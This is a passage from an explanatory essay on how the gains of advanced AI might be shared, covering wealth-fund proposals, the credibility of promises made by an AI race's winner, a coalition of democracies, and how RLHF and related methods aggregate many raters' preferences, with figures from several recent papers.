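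| Sanders's bill | Large AI companies, if it becomes law | 50% of each company | A later Congress could change the law |

Both sides could gain from these plans in ways that have little to do with fairness. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. In terms of the game above, they would be paying someone who could stop them. A government that owned half of an AI company would also lose money whenever it made the company slow down.

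"The public" in these plans mostly means Americans. Altman's $800 billion comes to about $2,400 per person in the United States, or less than $100 per person worldwide. The girl in Azerbaijan bears part of the risk but has no claim on an American fund.

Proposals for wider sharing bind hardly anyone. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General proposed a fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and training, but contributions from countries and companies would be voluntary. Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a share of a future model's computing capacity, to use, sell or give away. That would be closer to an equal share of what matters most in an economy run by AI, but people would keep their shares only as long as the data centre's owner let them.

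### Keeping a promise after the race is won

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to improve very rapidly. Before then, nobody knows who will win, and each party still needs other people's cooperation. But the winner has to keep the agreement afterwards, when they may know they have won and no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

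The reasons for sharing could change quickly. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that the United States should prefer a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. The two are equally good with linear utility, but the guaranteed share is better with diminishing marginal utility. This is a strong argument for sharing while the race is undecided. Once the United States has won, it is choosing between 80% and 100%, and it would get nothing in return for giving up the other 20%.

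A promise to share wealth can become harder to keep as that wealth grows. Suppose a company that cares only about money has promised to give away 5% of its value, and breaking the promise would cost it $100 billion in fines and lost trust. It would pay the $50 billion it owed at a value of $1 trillion, but at $10 trillion it would owe $500 billion and save money by breaking the promise, unless the penalty had grown too. A company with even a little generosity might still pay, but the other parties would have to trust that generosity in advance.

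Their doubts also raise what they will demand today. In the game above, the insiders wanted more than 20 units to give up their chance of seizing the machine. If they think there is only an even chance that others will keep the bargain, they will want a promise of more than 40. Similarly, MacAskill said in a 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he thinks rebellions are rarer in rich democracies partly because people have a lot to lose, and partly because they can count on keeping it if they don't rebel.

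One remedy is to transfer shares or money early, so that a winner who didn't want to share would have to take them back rather than just not pay. But ownership still depends on courts, and Forethought suggests that a project controlling superintelligence might gradually turn into something like a world government. The project might give power back to others, but that would be its own decision.

Another way to make sharing more likely is to spread the physical means of building AI across countries. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential chips or the machines for making them, which gives them bargaining power over any country that wants to build superintelligence alone. Allies could increase that power by building their own data centres and chip factories. But a leading country could escape the pressure once its AI could produce everything it needed at home.

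MacAskill also recommends agreements with an expiry date. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent agreements began five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An expiry date is a sensible way to avoid locking in a mistake, but it could be dangerous for weaker parties in an AI project. If their guaranteed share expires after the leader has stopped needing them, they will have to renegotiate when their bargaining position is weakest.

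### MacAskill's case for a coalition of democracies

In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill argued that a group of democracies would be safer than one country building superintelligence alone. Any single democracy might become authoritarian during the transition, and one person could then gain total power. Even five countries would be unlikely to all become authoritarian. They would also write the AI's rules together, and each would have reason to forbid it from helping anyone overthrow another member's democracy.

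Suppose each of five democracies has a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is about 0.03%, that at least three do is about 6%, and that at least one does is about 67%. The coalition is therefore much safer than a single country if several members must approve any important use of the AI, but more dangerous if any one member could seize it. If only the United States could seize it, perhaps because all the data centres were there, the risk would still be 20%.

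The risks may not be independent either. If there is a 10% chance that AI-powered propaganda or mass unemployment will bring down democracy in all five countries, adding more members of the same kind can't reduce the risk below 10%.

Wiblin told MacAskill that some readers had found the proposal dystopian because an American-led project would have to suppress its competitors to stay safe, which seemed to set up exactly the seizure of power that MacAskill and his colleagues warn about. MacAskill admitted "a huge tension" and called this the main worry. He defended the proposal by saying that he had been trying to design the best version of such a project, and that the likely alternative was a project run by the United States alone. That gives America's allies a good reason to prefer the coalition, but it is less persuasive to anyone who thinks that several competing companies and countries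 would be safer than either project.

The coalition would also have to decide what to share with everyone else. A coalition of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France, for example, would include less than a tenth of the world's people. Its members could restrain one another and still agree to keep most of the gains.

China is the hardest case. MacAskill's 2025 essay suggested that China might let the United States go ahead alone if the United States credibly promised to share power and benefits and to respect China's sovereignty. He proposed tracking computing power and researchers to check compliance by both sides. This could help China detect a second, hidden American project, but it couldn't show whether the Americans would still share after winning. He also thought that a coalition without China might have a larger lead and be better able to make credible commitments. The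 lead would give the coalition more time to be careful, but it would also limit what China could do if the coalition broke its word.

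## What do today's AI systems do when they merge many people's preferences?

A coalition that kept its promises would still need a method for deciding how one machine should act on many people's wishes. AI companies already use such methods on a small scale whenever they train a chatbot on the judgements of people who disagree.

### From raters' choices to one reward function

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. The company collects many such choices and trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score. Training usually assumes that a rater picks answer A over answer B with probability

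*1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))*

Here *r(A)* and *r(B)* are the two scores. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 10 points gives more than 99.9%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The company then adjusts the language model to write answers with higher scores, while limiting how much its behaviour changes.

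The formula describes a single imaginary rater. Real raters disagree, but the reward model has no record of who made which choice, so each answer gets one score for all of them. The reward function therefore combines the raters' preferences, even if nobody at the company decided how much each rater should count.

Suppose 75% of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit, 25% prefer answer B by 10 units, and each rater's own choices follow the formula. The first group picks A 73% of the time, and the second almost never does. Overall, A wins

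*0.75 × 0.731 + 0.25 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.548*

or about 55% of comparisons. To match this, the reward model has to score A about 0.19 higher than B, so it ranks A first. If we count each rater's less preferred answer as 0, A gives raters 0.75 units on average and B gives them 2.5.

Raising the minority's stake from 10 units to 1,000 would change almost nothing, because they already pick B nearly every time. The strength of the majority's preference matters more. If the majority preferred A by less than about 0.69 units, they would pick A less than two thirds of the time, and B would win.

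The noise in people's choices reveals something about how much they care, but using that information requires comparing the strength of preferences between people. The formula treats anyone who picks A 73% of the time as preferring it by 1 unit, much as Edgeworth wanted the smallest noticeable difference to count equally for everyone. A careless rater therefore has less influence than a careful one whose preferences are just as strong.

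### A voting rule nobody chose

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs of answers, this kind of training produces a reward model that ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer.

This makes the ranking depend on which answers the company generates, which Arrow's independence condition was meant to exclude. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone always picks the answer they prefer. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so B averages 70% and comes first. If the language model had never written C, A would have come first.

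Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for poorer students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer students a great deal.

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. But no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous choices of this kind. The paper also warns that the opposite error, serving whoever has the most extreme preferences, could be dangerous.

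One remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The researchers tried this on a dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on all the choices scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom of its estimated range, the better of their two models did so for 13%. That model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. Using the bottom of the range is a sensible precaution against dangerous answers, but on other subjects it could give a few objectors something close to a veto.

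### How much average utility can be lost?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use distortion to measure how much average utility a method can lose. Distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case for that method. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 4 means that people might get only a quarter of the average utility that was possible.

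Their utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number *β* measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. At *β* = 1, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73% of the time. At *β* = 10, they almost always do. Dividing the utilities in the earlier case by 10 puts them on this scale, with *β* = 10. B is then worth 0.25 on average and A only 0.075, so choosing B gives 3.3 times as much utility as choosing A.

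If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

*(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)*

when there are many possible answers. To see why, suppose that 4.8% of raters value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. At *β* = 10, every comparison splits almost exactly evenly, so even unlimited data gives no clue which answer is special. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.048, about five times as much as any other.

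A newer method called Nash learning reaches this limit. It looks for a lottery over answers that no other lottery would beat in more than half of comparisons. The method is named for Nash's work on games and doesn't use his bargaining rule.

| | *β* = 1 | *β* = 5 | *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, and the best any method can guarantee | 1.08 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Upper limit for RLHF if the model can change freely | 1.17 | 6.4 | 25 |

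RLHF's true worst case lies between the two rows. However, companies limit how far a model can drift from the original, and with that limit RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *β*. This can happen when most comparisons involve a popular answer that the original model almost never gives. The limit prevents the model from switching to that answer, so the company has to choose between two others. Their scores mostly reflect how they compared with the popular answer, so the much worse one may score higher.

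Nash learning's guarantee covers only the worst case. In the example with two answers, it would still choose A, because A wins 55% of comparisons. Since theorists construct the worst cases, the table doesn't show how much utility ordinary chatbots lose.

### Protecting the people who do worst

A model can satisfy people well on average while serving a minority badly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) sorted raters into groups with similar preferences, learned a separate reward function for each, and trained the model to help whichever group was doing worst. In tests with artificial groups, they reported that the minority's win rate was more than 33% higher than under ordinary RLHF, without hurting the majority. The method won't always avoid such harm, since the worst-off group may gain very little from a change that makes everyone else much worse off.

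Guaranteeing everyone a minimum is less extreme. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to maximise a weighted sum of utilities while guaranteeing this minimum. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the options, such as how many years of life a transplant would add. The best solution then also maximises a weighted sum with no minimum but with extra weight on the people who would otherwise fall below it. So whoever sets a minimum is also choosing weights, though they learn what those weights are only after the calculation.

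They also describe RLHF as equivalent, on average, to drawing a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice, if the questions in training resemble those the AI meets later. In the earlier case, the AI would give answer A 55% of the time and B 45%, for an average of about 1.5 units. That is better than always giving A, which is the result under the Borda ranking if a company pushes the model all the way towards the highest score.

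If raters always pick the answer they prefer, and each is equally likely to judge any question, this procedure has the same average effect as a random dictator, which is the starting point for bargaining in Yudkowsky's parliament. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much utility a random dictator would lose in four sets of real choices. They measured each person's gain over what that person would get if the AI chose at random, then compared the total gain under a random dictator with the largest total possible.

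| Subject of the choices | Share of the possible gain lost |
|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which answer from a language model is better | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% |

The losses were larger where majorities were narrower. Some of these figures are uncertain. The food data came from only 19 people, who made 45 choices each. For self-driving cars, the fitted preferences predicted only 60% of a person's other choices, little better than a coin toss, compared with 88% for kidneys. All four figures are for the random dictator, and RLHF would differ from it to the extent that raters are less decisive.

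The data on language models covered 2,387 people. Under the plain sum, RLHF and the random dictator, some of them did worse than if the AI had chosen at random. Guaranteeing everyone at least what a random choice would give them lowered the average, because protecting a small number of people left everyone else worse off.

Unlike a random dictator, RLHF gives raters a reason to lie, because they can gain influence by picking their favored option more often than their actual preferences would lead them to. For example, if everyone in the 75% majority always picked A, A would win 75% of comparisons instead of 55%.

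Medical researchers and computer scientists have also built an explicit group utility function for heart transplant policy. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the overall results of different policies, such as deaths on the waiting list and survival after a transplant, instead of choosing between two patients. Each person answered about 40 questions. The researchers combined the answers into one utility function and had a computer search for a policy that maximised it. Measured by that function, current US policy achieves 66% of what would be possible with perfect hindsight, and the new policy achieves 95%.

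This shows that optimising an explicit group function can work in practice. It gives little evidence about whether the function weighs people fairly, because the researchers used the same function to judge the result. They also had to choose how to normalise people's priorities before combining them.

### Can one system leave everyone better off?

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, ask when a single system leaves every type of user better off than deciding alone, which they call uplift. In their model, an algorithm picks a shortlist and each person chooses from it, sometimes making a mistake.

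In one of their examples, Alice wants to take the first of three routes, but 10% of the time she mistakes the second for the best. If a map shows her only the first and third routes, she always chooses correctly. Suppose Bob prefers the third route and also mistakes the second for the best 10% of the time. The same map helps both of them, although they prefer different routes.

Uplift can conflict with maximising the sum. If 99% of people share the same preferences and 1% have the opposite ones, the shortlist with the highest total suits the 99% and may leave the 1% worse off than with no help. Song and colleagues show that adding some randomness can help, because the minority's favourite then appears occasionally and everyone else can ignore it. But in some cases no system can leave everyone better off.

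Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that chatbots with user accounts can give different people different answers. If half of users want one answer and half want another, a single answer satisfies half of them, while personalised answers can satisfy them all.

Their method uses one comparison from each person and extends Nash learning's guarantee to every group listed in advance, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, meaning it got about 93% of what the best single lottery for it would have given. With ordinary Nash learning, the average distortion was 1.28, or about 78%.

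These results are encouraging for chatbots, route planners and coffee, where each person can take a different option, but they don't apply to choices everyone has to share, such as whether to dam a river.

### Looking for statements people can share

Another approach is to ask people to agree on principles. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, wrote a version with public input in 2023. About 1,000 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The model trained on the resulting constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

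The project's voting software, Polis, sorts people into groups that vote alike and, for each statement, multiplies the groups' rates of agreement together. With two groups of equal size, a statement that 95% of one group and 30% of the other accept has an average of 62.5% and a product of 0.285. A statement that 60% of each group accept has a lower average but a higher product, 0.36. Like Nash's bargaining rule, the product favours statements that no group strongly rejects. It also gives a small group as much influence as a large one.

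The organisers left out statements on which the groups disagreed, including one that would have put individual liberty above collective welfare. That is reasonable for a chatbot, which can often avoid taking sides, but a group function for all of humanity would have to settle these disagreements.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, described in *Collective alignment*. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its written rules. The views mostly matched the rules, and OpenAI changed some rules where they differed. In both projects, the company decided what to do with the public's answers.

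The "Habermas machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps small groups write a joint statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 participants in Britain and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants first wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. A voting rule then chose a draft, the participants criticised it, and the machine revised it.

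Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points, and the revised statements reflected minority criticisms. Results were similar in a virtual assembly representative of the British population.

A 56% preference is a modest lead, and agreeing with a statement is much easier than giving up money or power. The machine also still has to aggregate preferences, because it uses a voting rule to choose between drafts. Its advantage is that people can change their minds and improve the options before anyone counts their preferences. CEV is supposed to do something similar with extrapolated people.

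### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that all these methods are wrong to start from preferences. In their view, a preference between two options leaves out much of what people value and why. Even one person's values may not all fit on a common scale, so a rational person need not maximise a utility function. They also object that expected utility theory allows any consistent preferences, including cruel ones.

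They would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, which everyone affected should negotiate and agree on. We already hold people in many jobs to such standards. An accountant who refuses to hide a client's income is following the rules of her profession, not adding up what her client and the taxpayers want. Different AI systems could then serve people with very different values, as long as each followed rules that limited harm and benefited everyone.

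This approach leaves a group far fewer questions to settle. People who could never agree on the best future may still agree that an assistant shouldn't lie. The approach also gives a better explanation of why an AI should refuse to help with cruelty than a rule that counts cruel preferences and relies on other preferences to outweigh them.

But people who negotiate standards also have to be weighed against one another. Someone has to decide who is affected, how many representatives each group gets, and what happens if the representatives don't agree. A company that can release its system without an agreement has a stronger bargaining position than users who have no alternative. Polis has the same problem on a small scale, because choosing to multiply the groups' rates of agreement is a decision about how much each group counts.

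The proposal works best in a world with many AI systems of limited power. A single AI that could reshape most of the world would have no existing profession's rules to follow, and its standards would have to cover almost everything people disagree about.

### From a few thousand people to eight billion

Using only 2,387 people to represent humanity is not in itself the main difficulty. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when people are sampled at random from a population, the expected loss from using the sample has an upper limit that is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Quadrupling the sample halves this limit, however large the population is.

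Raters aren't a random sample of humanity, though. Companies choose and pay them, and the public-input project asked only Americans. Cederborg's objection to CEV depends on rare people with extreme preferences, and a sample can also miss them. If one person in a million had such preferences, the chance of finding at least one among 2,387 people would be only 0.24%.

Raters also compare two answers they can read in a minute, while few have ever had to choose between futures that last for millions of years. Better sampling can't supply preferences that people haven't formed yet. Even on familiar questions, people are not fully consistent. In the kidney study, participants changed their answer 6.9% of the time when the same question came up again.

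People who dislike how a chatbot weighs their preferences can ignore its answer or use another chatbot, and the company can retrain it. We can therefore learn a good deal from these experiments about how aggregation rules treat minorities, but very little about whether people would accept a rule they couldn't opt out of or change.
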